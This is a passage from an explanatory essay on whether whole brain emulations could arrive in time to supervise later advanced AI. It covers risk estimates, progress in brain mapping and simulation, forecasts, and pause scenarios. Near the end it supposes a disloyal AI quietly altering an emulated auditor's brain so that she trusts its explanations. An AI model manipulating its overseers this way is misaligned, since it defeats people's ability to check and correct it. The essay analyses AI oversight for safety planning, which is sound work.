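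Eth expects the later AI to be the greater danger, and argues that if a team of highly capable emulations couldn't make it safe, biological people would be even less likely to. This argument is a good reason to think b is lower than D, but it doesn't show by how much, and a tighter race could make b higher. Fast reactions, diverse overseers and extra research time lower b, but b would rise if AI needs far less computing than emulations do, or if its plans are too subtle for any human mind. The calculation also assumes that trying to build emulations produces them rather than neuromorphic AI.

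The two risks on the emulation route are connected, because surviving the first transition is some evidence that the emulations are loyal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the emulations are disloyal, and disloyal emulations cause a catastrophe half the time, which gives the 10% risk in the example. If people survive, the chance that the emulations are disloyal falls to 11%. Suppose also that the risk from the later AI is 15% with loyal emulations and 60% with disloyal ones. Then b, the AI risk after surviving the first transition, is 20%, and the total risk is 28%, slightly lower than on the direct route. If loyal emulations reduced the AI risk only to 20%, the total would be 32%, and going straight to AI would be safer.

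## Whether emulations would exist in time

Emulations can help supervise AI only if they exist while people can still control it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first emulations arrived. By late 2026, AI had already overtaken human experts at choosing research experiments and, with a mathematician's guidance, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The best models of whole brains reproduce a few behaviours of worms and flies and can't form lasting memories.

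### What researchers have mapped and simulated

In September 2026, researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives its size as 166,700 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

The table shows how far research has got with five species, based mostly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

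| Species | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | Crawling |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Parts of feeding, grooming and walking |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre | Activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer |
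| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | The number of neurons, with estimated wiring |

A wiring map can account for a surprising amount of behaviour. In 2024, a team fed simulated sugar signals into a model of the whole fruit fly brain, and its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. According to Asimov Press, however, the team had silenced most of the model to keep it from interfering with feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. But Nexithon Technologies notes that the fly can't learn, because the model has no rules for changing its own connections.

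Larger models are further from being copies of any real brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of a mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Researchers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't represent any particular mouse. A German team has run a network on the JUPITER supercomputer with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, objects that simulating something the size of a brain is not the same as simulating the brain.

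Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten features. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

### What is still missing

Scanning a human brain is mainly a problem of scale. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that 20 electron microscopes would need four years to scan a mouse brain. At the same rate, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue 16 to 24 times so that the connections are visible under ordinary light microscopes. It might reduce the work to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to about $4 billion, but engineers would first have to make the fastest of these microscopes sharp enough to trace the wiring.

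People would then have to correct the map. Experts working on the human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. According to Asimov Press, a Google tool called PATHFINDER reduces this work about 80-fold. That would still leave almost four billion hours, or a year's work for nearly two million people, but the tools are improving quickly, and many experts expect software to take over almost all of the checking.

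Finding out how neurons behave is harder than mapping how they connect. Modellers need recordings from living brains to learn how each neuron responds to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, half of a roundworm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's. Recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible, so researchers hope to learn from small animals how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

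Memory is harder still, because it depends on how connections change over hours and days. The microscopes that can show individual connections destroy the tissue, so researchers can't watch one connection change in an intact brain. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different stages. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion.

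Small errors in these rules could make an emulation unfit to be a supervisor. The essay compares the likely result to long-term drug use, which can leave a person recognisable but with altered emotions, learning and personality. An emulated auditor might pass every test on her first day and still change this much over a subjective year.

A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is still no scientific consensus on what makes an emulation "good enough". Another researcher there thinks a small worm is the most promising place to start.

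Asimov Press expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains and not to reproduce anyone's personality or memories. This would undermine the case for trusting emulations, which relies on knowing the original person. A composite emulation would have no record of past conduct, such as refusing bribes, and in this respect would be closer to neuromorphic AI than to a copy of a particular person.

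### How the forecasts compare

Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey and wrote the Asimov Press essay, thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

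*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If the AGI and emulation forecasts are both right, AGI will probably arrive at least a decade before the first human emulation. That first emulation might not reproduce a particular person.

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the essay puts annual spending in the low tens of millions of dollars. According to the essay, spending on the scale of AI investment could bring emulation much closer. But the work includes many physical steps that must be done in sequence, and Schons doubts that AI can speed up all of them.

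### How emulation research could speed up AI

Work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI before it produces emulations, as Bostrom feared. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns, a company could use the same method to build an AI without the character of any particular person.

Participants in a workshop at the 2011 Singularity Summit estimated an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before brain emulation. They leaned, by a very narrow margin, towards thinking that accelerating emulation research would increase the risk from AI. These were a small group's guesses, made before modern language models existed, and they are now partly out of date because de novo AI is well ahead of both neuromorphic AI and emulation.

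Some critics now argue that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. Researchers working towards a human emulation might first build an accurate model of a mouse cortex that can learn. Another group could copy it, make it a thousand times larger and train it on profitable tasks. The result might be very capable but lack the human feelings that made emulation seem safe, because nobody had needed to model them.

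A well-meaning project could create the same danger by itself. If it used machine learning to fill gaps in its data, it would tend to find settings that made the model work well, even if they differed from those in the original brain. The model would become more capable without becoming more human. Keeping the work secret might prevent others from copying it, but secrecy would be difficult for a project that needs thousands of staff and many years.

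A project could try to avoid the danger by copying the brain's electrical activity but not its rules for learning. The emulation might then behave like the original person for seconds or minutes, but it could not form the new memories that a supervisor needs. The ability to learn is also what AI developers would most want to copy.

Defenders of brain mapping reply that some kinds of research are much safer than others. A wiring map reveals more about what an animal has learned than about how it learned. Laboratories have studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so a complete map might add little that AI developers could use. It could reveal more about the small, irregular brain regions behind innate drives such as compassion. Safety researchers would like to understand those drives, while AI companies have less commercial reason to copy them.

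Another reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* credits the field with the original idea of a neural network and an early design for recognising images, but with almost nothing in the past five years. The essay estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying the two gives 0.21%, so the investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year until it arrives.

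The essay also considers a sudden breakthrough. If each decade brought a 20% chance of a discovery that advanced AI by five years, neuroscience would contribute 10% of progress on average. The same investment would then save about two and a half days a year.

These figures are reassuring about a modest grant today, but less reassuring about a project close to success. Neuroscience may have contributed little so far because researchers understood too little about the brain for their findings to be useful, whereas a team that could nearly emulate a human would understand far more.

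### The case for trying to get emulations first

In a 2017 paper, Eth accepts that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous kind, because it would be messier than other AI and lack human safeguards such as compassion. Eth therefore concludes that people should develop technologies that favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. The main candidate is nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record what happens inside living brain cells. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them.

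The current shortage of recordings supports Eth's view of what emulation needs. But recordings detailed enough to show how neurons learn would also help people build neuromorphic AI. Probes would have little effect on de novo AI, which is now more likely to arrive first.

In May 2023, thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether people could speed up emulation enough to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort must not create other serious risks.

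Some speakers were optimistic about the second condition. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years, and thought that scanning a brain would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The more recent estimate of $4 billion is at least 40 times as much. David Dalrymple presented a plan to combine expansion microscopy with experiments on living tissue and use AI to fill in the missing values. This might save years, but critics warn about this kind of gap-filling.

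The other conditions already looked doubtful. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. The workshop's participants hoped emulations could help to oversee AI and make it safe, but they recognised that insights into human thought might speed up AI development. The workshop awarded $6,000 in total to three projects, and the top prize went to a plan to survey scanning methods.

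Jacob Cannell, another speaker, argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI. Emulations need so much computing that they would probably cost more, so governments or AI companies would have to pay for them as a safety measure, years before knowing whether they worked.

### Emulations before AGI

In the original proposal, emulations arrive first, and "later AI" means every AGI that anyone builds. People would have to trust the emulations and whoever made and owned them, but not any advanced AI.

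Emulations could still arrive in time if AI progress stalls for decades or if emulation suddenly becomes much easier. For example, a wiring map might contain nearly all the information needed, and the fruit fly models give this idea a little support. But AI keeps improving, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which is one of the remaining steps. People who need a plan for controlling the next generations of AI can't count on emulations arriving first.

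### Emulations built with the help of advanced AI

An AGI could take over much of the work. It could check the wiring map, choose experiments and write the simulation software, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak into tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the time for each stage:

| Stage | Time with AGI's help |
|---|---|
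| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

Most stages can't start until the previous one is finished, so together they take 7 to 20 months. According to the essay, six months is possible if everything works the first time, but more than a year is more realistic. A careful team might also test the method on monkeys.

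"Later AI" means the successors of the AI that helped to build the emulations. Several generations could arrive during the project, since AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled every three months. If the project took a year and that rate continued, AI would be 16 times as efficient at choosing experiments by the time the first emulation started running.

People would also have to trust the AI that built their supervisors. A disloyal AI might adjust an emulated auditor's brain so that she found the AI's explanations slightly more convincing. Her memories and manner could still seem normal, and examiners could not compare her with the original, who would have died before or during the scan. People who cannot verify that such an AI is honest have little reason to rely on an emulation it built, while those who already can have much less need for emulated supervisors.

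They could reduce this problem by giving the AI only work that others can check. For example, several AI systems from different companies could trace the same neurons, and people could inspect the original images wherever the results differed. The rules for learning would be harder to check, because nobody has the recordings needed to test them. A weaker AI that people already understood would also be safer than the newest model, but the project would take longer.

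### Emulations built during a long pause

If governments agreed to pause the development of more advanced AI, researchers could have time to create emulations first. The later AI systems would then be those built after the pause, possibly on terms that emulations had helped to set.

The pause would have to last until the emulations were ready. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats a pause as having the same chance of collapsing every month. If it lasts L years on average and the emulation project needs T years, the chance that it lasts long enough is

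e^(−T/L).

The table compares a one-year project, which would need help from an existing AGI, with a 25-year project that doesn't use one.

| Average length of the pause | Ready in 1 year | Ready in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Almost none |
| 10 years | 90% | 8% |
| 50 years | 98% | 61% |

Research done now could make emulations available sooner, but the essay estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save only about 0.3 months, because an AGI would soon redo most of the work. At best, this would raise the chance of finishing in time by less than one percentage point. The estimate applies to the one-year project. Early research would be much more valuable if the pause began before AGI existed, because no AGI could do the work instead.

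The essay gives a chance of about 1% that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to such a pause. That figure is little more than a guess, but an agreement lasting decades would clearly be hard to keep. People would have to trust governments to enforce it on their own companies and armed forces as well as on rivals.

They would also have to trust the emulation researchers. A laboratory modelling the cortex could be building neuromorphic AI, and inspectors might not be able to tell. Speeding up AI by a few days matters little while companies are racing, but one leaked learning method could end a pause. Governments could limit this risk by allowing brain mapping and restricting research into how the brain learns, but without that research the emulations could not remember from one day to the next what the AI had done.
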